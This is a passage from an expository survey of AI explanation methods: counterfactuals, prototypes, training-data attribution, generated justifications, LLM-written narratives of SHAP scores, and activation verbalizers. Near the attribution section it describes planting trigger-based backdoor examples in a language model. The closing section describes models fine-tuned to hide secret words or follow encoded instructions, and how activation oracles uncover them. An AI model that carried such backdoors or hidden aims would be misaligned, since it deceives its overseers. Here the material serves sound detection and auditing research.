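The two past patients in the toy model can serve in these roles. A has the same activations as the new patient except for oxygen, and the first network would not recommend admitting A. A is therefore a poor precedent but a good counterfactual, because it shows that the recommendation would have been different with milder oxygen loss. B differs only in the scanner, so B is both a precedent and a semi-factual, because the network would have recommended admission even without the portable scanner. For a doctor who worries about the scanner, B is more useful than another patient with the same readings. The comparison is also guaranteed to be true of the network, because the module ran the network on both patients.

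Real records rarely contain such clean comparisons. The closest past case with a different outcome, the *nearest unlike neighbour*, may differ from the new case in many features. Keane and Smyth (2020) therefore look for pairs of past cases that have opposite outcomes and differ in at most two features. They take the pair most relevant to the new case and change the same features in the new case, using values from real cases to avoid implausible combinations. Their method needs only the network's predictions. Another method, Native Guide, works on signals such as heartbeats. It uses the nearest unlike neighbour to alter the part of the signal that matters most to the network's classification.

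PIECE, which Kenny and Keane developed for images, identifies which of the network's learned features in an image would be exceptional in the alternative class and changes them. It produces a semi-factual if it stops just before the network's answer changes, and a counterfactual if it goes just past that point. In one example, it redrew an 8 that the network had misclassified as a 3 so that the network would classify it correctly.

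The altered cases are generated, so a doctor can't look up what happened to those patients, as they could for patient A. The farmer's counterfactual shows that the network would predict 28 tons with more fertiliser, but the grass might not grow as predicted, particularly if the network learned from farms where heavy fertiliser use went along with better soil.

### Prototypes for a network already in use

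A module can retrieve examples of each feature that contributed to the output, rather than cases similar to the whole input. *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) does this for trained image classifiers, borrowing the idea from networks built to classify by comparison with typical examples. An image classifier's last layers contain many *channels*, each a grid of activations covering the image. For every channel, EPIC finds the five training images that activate it most and uses them as the channel's *prototypes*.

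In an ordinary network, a channel's prototypes often have little in common, because several channels respond to the same parts of an image. EPIC therefore trains a matrix **U** that mixes the channels into new, more distinct ones. The training maximises *purity*, measured at the point in a prototype image where the channel is most active:

purity = activation of the channel ÷ √(sum of the squared activations of all channels)

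If the channel has an activation of 4 at that point and the only other active channel has 3, the purity is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. If no other channel is active, the purity is 1.

Mixing the channels would normally change the network's output. To prevent this, EPIC multiplies the weights of the final layer, **A**, by the inverse of **U**, and the two cancel out for any list of averaged activations **v**:

(AU⁻¹)(Uv) = Av

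A standard network that classified 80.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly kept exactly that accuracy with EPIC. InfoDisent, an earlier prototype method that modifies the final layer, reduced it to 67.8%. To explain a new image, EPIC selects the new channels that contribute most to the predicted class and displays their prototypes. It works only on networks that average each channel over the image and then apply a single linear layer.

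Any invertible matrix would keep the output the same, so an unchanged output does not show which explanation is faithful. In the toy model, we can replace the oxygen and scanner features with their sum, 2 + 3 = 5, and their difference, 2 − 3 = −1. With weights of 0.8 and 0.7, these contribute 4.0 and −0.7, which add up to the same 3.3 as before. This patient's score is still 2.8, and every other patient's score is unchanged too. But the top reason is now a mixture of low oxygen and portable scanner, and the prototypes would be patients who had both. EPIC chooses among the possible mixtures by purity, which probably makes the prototypes easier to understand, but high purity is not evidence that the network itself uses those features separately.

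All of these methods show past cases, but a hospital may not be allowed to share its patients' images. *ProDG*, by Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026), generates prototypes instead. For each channel, it adjusts the numerical form of a text prompt until an image generator produces pictures that activate that channel with high purity. It trains the mixing matrix at the same time and cancels the matrix out in the final layer, as EPIC does.

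In a user study, participants picked the right explanation 73% of the time with ProDG, compared with 57% for EPIC. However, the ProDG participants chose between prototypes for the most strongly activated classes and prototypes for random classes, while the EPIC participants had to tell apart the network's two leading classes, which is probably harder.

Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that ProDG may work poorly for concepts the image generator has not learned, so specialised fields would need their own generators. The prompts could also introduce errors, because they start as class names and training penalises them for moving far from those names. If a chest X-ray network relied on a mark left by the portable scanner, a prompt that began as "pneumonia" might never produce a picture of the mark.

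## Are the similar cases the ones the model learned from?

Suppose a module supports the recommendation to admit a new patient by showing patient B, whom the network would also admit. The doctor could take this in three ways:

1. The two patients resemble each other. Anyone can check this against the records without using the network.
2. The network treats the two patients alike, as their activations or contributions would show.
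3. The network would answer differently about the new patient if B had not been in its training data. This is a claim about training, and no comparison of the two patients can establish it.

The first two claims can be true of a patient who arrived last week, after training ended, but the third can't. Twin systems retrieve cases from the network's own training data, which makes the third claim easy to assume.

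### Removing a case and retraining

*Training influence* is the effect of a training case on the network's output for a new one. Researchers call the direct test, which deletes the case and retrains the network, *leave-one-out retraining*:

influence of case z = loss on the new case without z − loss on the new case with z

The *loss* is the number that training is designed to reduce, and it rises as the network gives less probability to the answer being scored. If that answer is the network's own recommendation, a positive influence means that case *z* supported the recommendation. To measure every case's influence by retraining without it, a hospital with 20,000 patients in its training data would have to train 20,000 more networks.

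### Estimating the effect without retraining

Statisticians developed *influence functions* in the 1970s and 1980s to estimate how much a result depends on single data points. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to modern machine learning. Let θ be the weights after training on *n* cases, *R* the average loss over those cases and *L*(*z*) the loss on case *z*. The derivation has five steps:

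1. Give case *z* a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises *R* + ε*L*(*z*). Setting ε to −1/*n* takes *z* out of the average.
2. At a minimum the gradient is zero. If the weights move by Δ, then ∇R(θ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ + Δ) = 0.
3. For a small move, the gradient changes roughly in a straight line, so ∇R(θ + Δ) ≈ ∇R(θ) + HΔ. The *curvature matrix* **H** (also called the Hessian) records how the slope for each weight changes as the weights change. ∇R(θ) is zero because the original training also ended at a minimum.
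4. This leaves HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ) ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ).
5. Set ε to −1/*n*, and multiply the change in the weights by the gradient of the loss on the new case. Writing *g* for the gradients:

change in loss after removing z ≈ (1/n) × g(new) · H⁻¹g(z)

Koh and Liang describe the curvature term as the "resistance" of the other training cases. If case *z* shifts the weights in a direction that hardly affects the other cases, removing it changes the weights a lot. A network with a million weights has a curvature matrix with a trillion entries, so they estimate the product of H⁻¹ and *g*(new) without building the matrix. They do this once for each new case and reuse the result for every training case.

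The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped with a single minimum, that training reached that minimum, and that removing a case barely changes the weights. Logistic regression, which works like a one-layer network, can meet these conditions. A deep network's loss usually has many minima, and developers often stop training before reaching one.

### A similar case with little influence

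Suppose a network has two weights and **H** is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged. The estimated influence is then the dot product of the two gradients, divided by *n*.

| Case | Gradient | Product with new case | Cosine with new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| New case | (1, 0) | | |
| Near-duplicate that the network fits well | (0.01, 0) | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Less similar case that it fits badly | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.71 |

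A module that ranks cases by gradient cosine, the metric Hanawa and colleagues recommend for choosing precedents, would show the near-duplicate, even though removing the less similar case would have 50 times the effect. The near-duplicate has a tiny gradient because the network already predicts it correctly, so it has almost no effect on the final weights. This is also why mislabelled cases and outliers tend to rank as highly influential.

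The curvature can even reverse the sign. If the rows of **H** are (5, 2) and (2, 1), the products become 0.01 and −0.5, so removing the less similar case would make the network more confident in its answer. Koh and Liang found such reversals in a model that told handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the curvature, every 7 in the training data seemed to help the model recognise a new 7, although many did the opposite. In another test, some of the training images that most helped a network recognise a fish were photographs of dogs.

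Similar cases can also be the influential ones. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing all but four of the children from the training data. Three of those four had returned, and the model wrongly classified many children in the test data. For one such child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The model's coefficients did not reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature marking a patient as a child.

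### TracIn and TRAK

There is an objection to judging the near-duplicate by leave-one-out. If the training data contain two copies of a case, deleting one may change nothing, although the copies together taught the network the answer. (The two oxygen entries in the toy network hid each other's effect in the same way.) Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, therefore follow the training run itself. Their method, *TracIn*, adds up how far the loss on the new case fell each time training used case *z*. In practice it estimates this from *checkpoints*, copies of the network saved during training:

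TracIn score = Σ over checkpoints of step size × g(z) · g(new)

Suppose the near-duplicate and the new case both had a gradient of (1, 0) at an early checkpoint, before the network learned to fit the near-duplicate. The dot product of their gradients there was 1, so TracIn would give the near-duplicate a good deal of credit that the influence function misses.

But as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out, TracIn treats the training data as fixed, whereas earlier methods estimate what would happen if the data changed. Pruthi and colleagues claim to explain the fall in loss between the start and end of training. This is a causal account of one training run, but it leaves open whether the network would have learned the same thing from another patient if B had been absent. They also note that the formula gives a score for cases that were never in the training data,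 so a high score doesn't prove that the network learned from the case.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) estimates the results of retraining. It approximates the network's output as a linear function of its weights near their trained values, which turns the problem into logistic regression. It then compresses the gradients with random projections, applies an established leave-one-out formula and averages over several networks, each trained on a random part of the data. Finally, it shrinks all the scores towards zero, which reduces the smallest to zero. The averaging matters because two training runs on the same data can produce networks that behave differently, and no training case can explain the difference.

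### How well the estimates predict retraining

Koh and Liang found that influence functions closely matched the results of retraining for logistic regression. For a small image network with 2,616 weights, the estimated and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86 across the 100 most influential cases.

This did not carry over reliably to larger networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared the two rankings of training cases for the handwritten digit that each network got most wrong. The rank correlation was 0.87 for the same kind of small network, 0.51 for one with 44,000 weights and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. The correlation for ResNet-50 was higher on small colour photographs, at 0.36, but on ImageNet the correlations were below 0.15 for both photographs tested. For a tiny network trained on flower measurements, dropping the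 usual penalty on large weights also cut the correlation from 0.97 to 0.51.

Retraining was itself an unreliable benchmark on ImageNet. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more passes without removing any images, the loss on one of the photographs fell by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, reply that the estimates are fairly accurate answers to a different question. They split the mismatch with retraining into five parts. Two are real errors, from the straight-line approximation and from solving the equations approximately, and these were small for most networks. The other three reflect a change of question:

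- Retraining starts from the original initial weights, while an influence function starts from the trained ones.
- The usual calculation adds a *damping* term to keep the mathematics stable, which also holds the new weights close to the old.
- If the original training stopped early, retraining also picks up the effect of training for longer.

According to Bae and colleagues, influence functions estimate how the trained network would change if it had to fit case *z* less well while keeping its weights and its other predictions close to what they were. They call this the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). For five networks trained on handwritten digits, the influence estimates correlated at 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF, but at only −0.55 to 0.45 with the results of retraining from scratch. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) also uses the PBRF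 as the quantity to estimate for language models.

The reply is convincing about what the formula computes, and the PBRF is good enough for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled cases. It is less useful to the doctor, because someone told that the network learned its answer from patient B will think the answer depended on B, and a high correlation with the PBRF is not evidence of that.

TRAK comes closer to answering the doctor's question. To test it, Park and colleagues trained networks on 100 random halves of the data. They added up the scores of the cases in each half and checked whether the totals ranked the networks' outputs correctly. On a standard set of small photographs, the rank correlation reached about 0.36. Across their tests, TRAK roughly matched *datamodels* with less than a hundredth of the computation. Datamodels fit scores to the results of many thousands of retrained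 networks. Influence functions and TracIn did much worse than TRAK. A correlation of 0.36 is useful for studying a dataset, but I would not want a hospital to rely on it to name a single patient.

Park and colleagues also compared influence with similarity, on networks that learn to match photographs with captions. For each of 100 photographs, they removed 400 training examples, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained. Removing the examples TRAK ranked highest lowered the match between the photograph and its caption by 0.36, while removing the nearest neighbours lowered it by 0.11, less than a third as much. For one photograph, the nearest neighbour, a picture of a polar bear, had a negative TRAK score.

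### Choosing what to attribute

More recent work has reduced the computation each estimate needs. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) does most of the computation before anyone uses the model, so each explanation needs only two ordinary runs of the model. It still estimates the same quantity as an influence function, so the dispute over what that quantity means also applies to it. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) has the more ambitious goal of predicting how a model would behave under any weighting of its training data.

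The accuracy of influence estimates remains a problem for large language models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that much of the disagreement between methods arises because they measure different things. A user has to specify which behaviour to explain, what to do to the training case and how the model then responds. On a simple model where they could calculate the effects exactly, changing any one of these choices could change the ranking of the training cases.

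They also tested this on Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights. They planted training examples that taught it to answer wrongly when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. Other examples contained the same trigger in harmless contexts, with correct answers. The attribution methods had to find the harmful examples and were scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and random ranking gets about 0.1. TracIn scored 0.48 when it measured the loss on the model's whole response, but 0.87 when it measured only the score of the chosen answer. TRAK scored at most 0.19, so its advantage over TracIn in Park and colleagues' tests did not hold here.

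Similarity between the model's activations scored 0.49, but it flagged 21% of the harmless look-alikes, twice as many as random choice. TracIn's better version flagged 0.1%. Removing the top tenth of that version's list cut the rate of wrong answers on triggered questions from 81% to about 5%, with little effect on other questions. This is strong evidence that the removed examples caused the wrong answers in a large model, though the behaviour was planted and the examples were removed as a group.

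### Matching text and tracing a fact

For language models, the past case is usually a document. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's output back to trillions of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of training text. It looks for the longest stretches of the output that appear word for word in the training data, then uses BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, to rank the documents that contain them. The system finds matching text but does not estimate what the model would have written without a given document, so a match cannot support the third claim.

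Exact matching can also miss the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke the match, and in longer passages the remaining fragments were so common that the true source no longer ranked first.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a model whose outputs users can trace to input words, concepts and training data. In their introduction, they write that input words "affect" the output and concepts "contribute" to it, but they use no causal verb for the training data. To correct an error, they retrieve "similar training data" and then adjust a concept inside the model. This adjustment would work even if the retrieved data had not caused the error.

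Park and colleagues tested whether the texts that state a fact are also the ones that taught it to a language model. They further trained a model with 300 million weights on a set of short texts and used only facts that it got right after this training but not before. An existing benchmark lists which of the texts state each fact. They scored each method for tracing facts to training texts by how near the top it ranked a text that states the fact (1 means always first). They then removed the texts each method picked, retrained the model and measured how much its accuracy fell.

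| Texts removed | Score for finding texts that state the fact | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked by BM25 | 0.77 | 10% |
| Top-ranked by TRAK | 0.42 | 34% |
| All those listed as stating the fact | | 12% |

TRAK was worse than a plain word search at finding texts that state a fact, but much better at finding those the model needed in order to answer. Park and colleagues suggest that the model may combine facts from different texts, such as that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt. It may also learn a pattern of wording, so that a text calling a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian" could help it answer that a person from Korea is "Korean". Park and colleagues say the benchmark may also contain errors, but doubt that these explain so large a gap.

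"TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale" distinguishes *fact tracing*, which finds texts that state a fact, from *behavior tracing*, which finds the training texts that led to a model's output, and claims only the second for TRAK. A doctor who wants to check a statement about a drug needs a document that states it, and an ordinary search will often find a better one than TRAK. A developer who wants to stop the model from repeating a false statement needs the training texts that led to it, which may not mention the drug at all.

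## How is the evidence turned into a written justification?

A list of feature contributions or a similar past patient still leaves the doctor to put the reason into words, so many explanation modules include a component that writes the justification. This component can be reliably faithful only about things it has information on. Some components receive only the input and the recommendation, while others also receive information about where the base model attends or how much each feature contributed.

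### Sentences that fit the class

In *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016), Hendricks, Akata and colleagues started with a network that identified 200 species of North American birds with 84% accuracy. They added a text generator that receives the predicted species and the activations of the network's next-to-last layer, and writes a sentence one word at a time. For a western grebe, they wanted a reason such as "a long white neck, pointy yellow beak, and a red eye".

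The generator learned from sentences that people had written to describe photographs of birds, not to explain how to identify them. "This is a white bird with grey wings" is a good description, but it fits many species. Training therefore minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = −log p(human-written words | image, species) − λ × average p(species | generated sentence)

The first part trains the generator to imitate the human descriptions. The second part rewards it using a separate classifier, which reads only the generated sentence and estimates the probability that it describes the correct species. This reward is higher when the sentence mentions properties that set the species apart, such as the grebe's red eye. λ controls how much the reward counts.

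The reward does not depend on the photograph, so the generator can earn it by listing the typical markings of a species whether or not the bird has them. The species label helps the generator guess those markings. When Hendricks and colleagues labelled a photograph of a cliff swallow as a painted bunting, a much more colourful species, the generator described a "small bird with a red belly and a blue head".

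They also trained a version that received only the label, not the photograph. It described every downy woodpecker as having a red spot on its head, including one that had none. Even so, its sentences matched people's descriptions of the photographs slightly better than did the sentences of a version that saw only the photograph. Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences of five versions for 91 photographs, and the full system's average rank of 2.78 was only a little better than the label-only version's 2.92. Much of what reads like a description of the photograph can evidently come from the label.

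*Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) adds a critic that splits each sentence into phrases and checks whether the image contains what each phrase describes. This could catch the swallow's red belly, but not a red eye that the bird has and the classifier ignored, because neither the generator nor the critic receives information about which activations raised the score for the species. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledged this. They chose to build a system for justification rather than "introspection", their word for transparency, because they thought justification would be more useful to non-experts.

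### Tying the words to where the model attends

A generator's explanations can match the base model's computation more closely if the generator has to use the same parts of the input. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, with a network that controls a car's acceleration and steering from dashcam video. The controller uses *attention*, which means it divides each image into 240 regions and gives each one a weight. The weights add up to 1, and regions with larger weights have more influence on the later layers.

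They compared three generators, all of which received the controller's output. The *strongly aligned* generator reuses the controller's attention weights. The *weakly aligned* one computes its own, but training penalises differences from the controller's:

penalty = λ × Σ over frames and regions of α × log(α ÷ β)

Here α is the controller's weight for a region and β is the generator's. The third generator computes its own weights without a penalty, and Kim and colleagues call its output *rationalization*.

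Three judges rated the explanations for 250 stretches of video. At least two of them accepted 66.0% of the explanations from the weakly aligned generator, 64.0% of the rationalizations and 62.4% of the explanations from the strongly aligned generator. The top two differ by only five explanations, which could easily be chance. Both aligned generators had a clearer advantage in automatic comparisons with human-written explanations.

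Neither measure tests faithfulness, because both compare the text with what people would say. The human explanations came from people who watched videos of human drivers and explained the driving as an instructor might. Kim and colleagues point out that these explanations are rationalizations, and that nobody can supply the controller's real reasons as training data. They also give a more informative example, in which the controller attended to a vehicle ahead. The aligned generators produced explanations such as "because the car in front is moving slowly", while the unaligned generator did not mention the vehicle and produced "because it's turning to the right".

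Alignment limits which image regions the generator can draw on, but not what it writes about them. A region with no attention weight cannot affect the controller, but a region with a large weight may not have affected it either. If both networks attend to a junction, the generator could cite the red light when the controller had reacted to the brake lights next to it. Changing the light to green in the video and running the controller again would show whether it had reacted to the light.

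A highlighted image next to the text can also suggest a connection that does not exist. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that answers questions about photographs, writes a reason and highlights the evidence. When asked whether a meal is healthy, it answers no, mentions a hot dog and highlights it. However, the highlighting shows the attention of the explanation module, which is separate from the attention of the network that chose the answer.

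Attention improved the written explanations. Judges rated 45.1% of them at least as good as a human-written one, compared with 40.1% for a version without attention. For a related task, naming the activity in a photograph, the figures were 38.2% with attention and 21.4% without.

The explainer's highlighting also matched the regions that people had marked as evidence better than the answering network's own attention did. Its rank correlation with those regions was 0.34 for questions and 0.39 for activities, compared with 0.22 and 0.01 for the network's attention. Park and colleagues present this as a benefit of training on explanations, which it is for a justification. But a user who saw only the explainer's highlighting would not learn that the answering network's attention on the activity photographs was almost unrelated to what people considered evidence. In one case, the system wrongly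 answered "vacuuming", and the explainer highlighted an object that looked like a vacuum cleaner and justified the answer.

### Reasons borrowed from human players

Some developers do not claim to describe the computation at all. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, asked 60 people to play Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river, and to explain their moves aloud. The game paused for ten seconds after each move while software transcribed the explanation, and players could correct the text. This produced more than 2,000 examples of a move with a reason. (An earlier study, *Rationalization* (2017), recorded only 12 players and used their remarks to build a grammar for generating artificial training sentences.)

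Ehsan and colleagues trained a network of the kind used for machine translation to turn a game position and a move into a sentence such as "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log". The game-playing program itself learned by Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each possible move. Those estimates need not correspond to the plan described in the sentence.

Ehsan and colleagues write that their rationales "don't literally expose the inner workings" of a system, and that the method trades an accurate view of the system's decisions for speed. In their user studies, human players made the moves that participants saw, so the rationales had no system computation to describe.

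Researchers trained one explanation generator on a seven-by-seven window of squares around the frog in a game, which is enough for the program to play well, and another on the whole board. When asked which generator gave them more confidence in the frog's abilities, 48 participants chose the whole-board generator and 15 chose the other. The whole-board generator's explanations could mention a distant log that a program with only the small window could not have taken into account.

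This approach is honest as long as users know what they are reading. But a sentence beginning "I move to the left so I can" sounds like a report of a motive, and the person reading it may never see a disclaimer in the documentation.

### Language models that narrate feature scores

Many developers now compute feature scores, usually SHAP values, and ask a language model to write them up instead of training their own generator. Others have a language model read the activations directly. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026), the prompt describes the data and explains what SHAP values mean. It then gives the person's details next to those of accepted applicants, followed by the predicted probability, the decision threshold and the three features with the largest scores. It ends with instructions for the text.

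The simplest way to write up the toy model's evidence is to fill in a template:

*The network recommends [recommendation], with a score of [score] against a threshold of [threshold]. The largest contribution came from [feature], which [raised or lowered] the score by [amount].*

For the toy patient, this gives: "The network recommends admission, with a score of 2.8 against a threshold of 2. The largest contribution came from low blood oxygen, which raised the score by 3.0." Everything in it comes from the arithmetic, but it is stiff and does not help a reader who doesn't know what a contribution is. A language model with the same numbers might write:

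*We recommend admission mainly because the patient's low blood oxygen points to a serious lung infection. There has been some improvement since yesterday, but not enough to make discharge safe. The patient was also too ill to leave the ward for an X-ray.*

| Sentence | Supported by the evidence | Added by the writer |
|---|---|---|
| First | Low blood oxygen contributed 3.0, more than any other feature | The lung infection |
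| Second | Improvement lowered the score by 0.5, which left it above the threshold | The claim that discharge would be unsafe |
| Third | The portable scanner raised the score by 0.3 | The reason staff used the scanner |

The additions come from the language model's general knowledge of hospitals, and the network has no feature for infection or safety. They may well be true, and a doctor might make the same guesses. The third sentence is the most misleading because it describes a possible shortcut as a symptom, whereas a doctor who read "portable scanner used" might have asked why that mattered.

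The same problem arises when the module passes on a past case. The evidence shows that the network also recommended admission for patient B, who had the same oxygen activation but no portable scan. A claim that B recovered because of the admission would need support from the records.

*Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) warns that narratives can contain unsupported claims and confuse attribution with cause. For example, a rejected borrower who reads that a 48-month loan counted against the application may conclude that a shorter loan would have been approved, but the feature score does not establish this. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) cautions against using language models at all to narrate predictions from tabular data. It argues that these models process numbers as pieces of text and lose information about magnitude, and that their fluency gives users an illusion of understanding.

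### Checking a narrative against the scores

To check a narrative automatically, a second language model lists the value, direction and rank that the narrative gives for each feature, without seeing the original scores. A program compares this list with the scores. Van den Bulck and colleagues used this method on explanations for 400 people who had received an unfavourable decision about credit, promotion, schooling or law school admission. The predictions came from random forests, which combine many decision trees. The table gives the percentage correct for each of five writers, and how many of the top three features they mentioned.

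| Writer | Values | Direction | Order | Top features mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 99.9% |
| gpt-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.9% |
| mistral-large-2512 | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 99.6% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 97.0% |
| ministral-14b | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 94.3% |

Omissions were rare, and the more expensive models made fewer errors. In 86% of the errors in direction, the language model presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements *plausible falsehoods*. For example, having one to five years of work experience counted in favour of every employee who had it, but in 37 of 39 cases gpt-4o-mini presented it as counting against them, on the grounds that more experience goes with stability and commitment.

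The same model put the applicant's checking account first in its credit explanations, whatever that feature's actual rank. This would be dangerous when explaining the second toy network, which relies on the scanner, because the explanation might put low blood oxygen first and hide the fault.

The language models also invented causes when the evidence did not seem to support the decision. The study assigned students to remedial classes if their predicted chance of failing reached 10%. For a third of these students, all three top features pointed towards passing. An accurate narrative would have included this fact and the low threshold. Both Mistral models instead presented strengths as risks, with statements such as "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past" to students who had never failed a class. Some of gpt-4o-mini's narratives gave a student's poor health as a cause, although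 the prompt stated that the predictor had not used it.

The writer can also use the results of the check to revise the narrative. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) deliberately started with the worst of four batches, in which about 30 of 100 narratives contained an error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the features that had errors and the type of each error, and after it revised the narratives, only 3 were still unfaithful in the end. With more detailed instructions on how to correct each error, 8 or 9 were still unfaithful. Adding a component that suggested improvements to the flow of the text made the order of the features less accurate on four of the five datasets.

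The checkers also make mistakes. Van den Bulck and colleagues inspected 100 of their checker's lists by hand and found 94 fully correct. In a study by He and Martens, the checkers sometimes reported errors in faithful narratives, but a majority vote among five models improved the results for four of the five writers tested.

A more serious limitation is that the check covers only values, directions and ranks. The toy narrative above would pass because "a serious lung infection" is none of these. Van den Bulck and colleagues identified the mechanisms behind the invented reasons by reading the narratives. He and Martens also count a vague phrase such as "many" as correct because it gives no number to compare. They state that measuring faithfulness this way assumes the scores are faithful to the base model.

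### Narratives from a trained and a random predictor

A fluent narrative might ignore the scores and repeat what the language model learned about the subject in training. *DISSOLVR* (Ramani, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with a system that predicts how well substances dissolve. The base model consists of decision trees and a small attention layer, so it is not a deep network, but the writing step would work much the same way for one.

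Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the explanations in six stages. It describes the molecules, interprets the SHAP values, examines the decision paths, combines the results, checks them against the evidence and shortens the text. It does not receive the predicted solubility until the third stage, which makes it harder to interpret the SHAP values to fit the prediction.

Ramani and colleagues then used identical prompt templates to generate explanations for the trained predictor and for a randomly initialised copy. A language model rated how closely the two explanations agreed for each of 30 samples, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 1.83. This low agreement is good evidence that the text depends on the numbers in the prompt, because explanations drawn only from general chemistry should have been much more alike.

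Ramani and colleagues go further and call the narratives "strictly faithful" to those numbers. The test does not show this, because a writer that reversed the direction of every score would also produce different text for the two predictors. The comparison also lacks a baseline, such as the agreement between two explanations of the same trained predictor, so some of the disagreement could be ordinary variation in what the writer mentions. The two explanations also explained different predictions, which may be why agreement was lowest, at 1.37, for their conclusions.

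One of their own examples shows how the writer can add to the evidence. For the drug bezafibrate, a measure of the molecule's structural complexity had a SHAP value of −0.1845. The writer described this as "a significant energetic penalty (-0.1845) for cavity formation in the solvent". The predictor had not computed the energy needed to form a cavity. The writer supplied that mechanism from its knowledge of chemistry and attached the predictor's number to it. The checking stage still found no unsupported claims.

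Even if the writer reports every score accurately, the scores may not describe the base model. Suppose a faulty module explains the first toy network with the second network's contributions, 0.2 for oxygen and 4.5 for the scanner. An accurate writer would report that the portable scanner decided the case, which is false. If the module then took its scores from a network with random weights, both the scores and the text would change. The faulty module would therefore pass the DISSOLVR test, just as pure noise can pass the randomization test for heatmaps.

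Real scores can fail in this way too, as SHAP did on the direction of features' effects in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. Even if a narrative gave the direction of every one of those scores correctly, the reader would learn almost nothing about whether the features raised or lowered the output. SHAP may do better on tables of loan applicants, but establishing that requires more than comparing the text with the scores. It requires a removal or concept test on the base model, applied to the feature the sentence gives as the reason.

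## Can a language model put another model's internal state into words?

A *verbalizer* is a language model that receives the base model's activations and describes them in words, whereas the language models in the last section wrote up feature scores that another method had computed. A verbalizer works without a list of concepts, so it can describe something nobody thought to look for. It can also make things up, and users may not be able to tell whether a description came from the activations or from the verbalizer's own knowledge.

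All the base models in this section are language models. That makes the task easier, because the verbalizer can start as a copy of the model it describes.

### How an activation enters a prompt

Before its first layer, a language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Each layer updates the list without changing its length, so an activation from the middle of the model fits where an embedding would go. The developer writes a prompt such as "Describe the following:" with a placeholder token at the end, and replaces the placeholder's embedding with an activation from the base model. The verbalizer generates its answer one token at a time, as it would for any other prompt.

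Patchscopes, a method from 2024, does this without any training. The results are often poor, since a model has never met a middle-layer activation in the position of a word. Most newer methods train the verbalizer, and some also change how the activation goes in. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, add it to the verbalizer's own activation at the placeholder, after the second layer:

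new activation = h + ‖h‖ × (v ÷ ‖v‖)

Here *h* is the verbalizer's activation and *v* is the base model's. If *h* is (3, 4), which has length 5, and *v* is (0, 10), the result is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). The method uses addition because replacement made the activations grow far too large during training.

The formula keeps the direction of *v* but discards its length. In the toy hospital network, a patient with activations (2, 1, 3) scores 2.8, and one with (1, 0.5, 1.5) scores 1.4. The network recommends admission only for the first, but a verbalizer that rescales its input would receive the same vector for both. Rescaling probably loses less information in language models, because most of them already rescale activations between layers.

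### Training on questions with known answers

To train a verbalizer, researchers need activations paired with correct descriptions, but nobody knows what an arbitrary activation means. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) gets these pairs by giving the base model a known instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and recording its activations during a conversation. It then trains the verbalizer to use those activations to answer questions about the instruction, such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

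Karvonen and colleagues wanted to build an *activation oracle*, their term for a verbalizer that can answer any question. They added two kinds of task to the LatentQA data. In the first, the oracle answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the second, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations it receives. Any text can supply examples for the second task. The full training set had about a million examples.

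The main tests used models that researchers had fine-tuned to hide something. Twenty of them each gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time from activations on prompts that did not contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that inspects a model's internals. On models that secretly followed an encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. In another test, the oracle received the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. An auditing agent used the oracle's answers to identify the topic of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, and did about as well as a method that needed tuning for each model.

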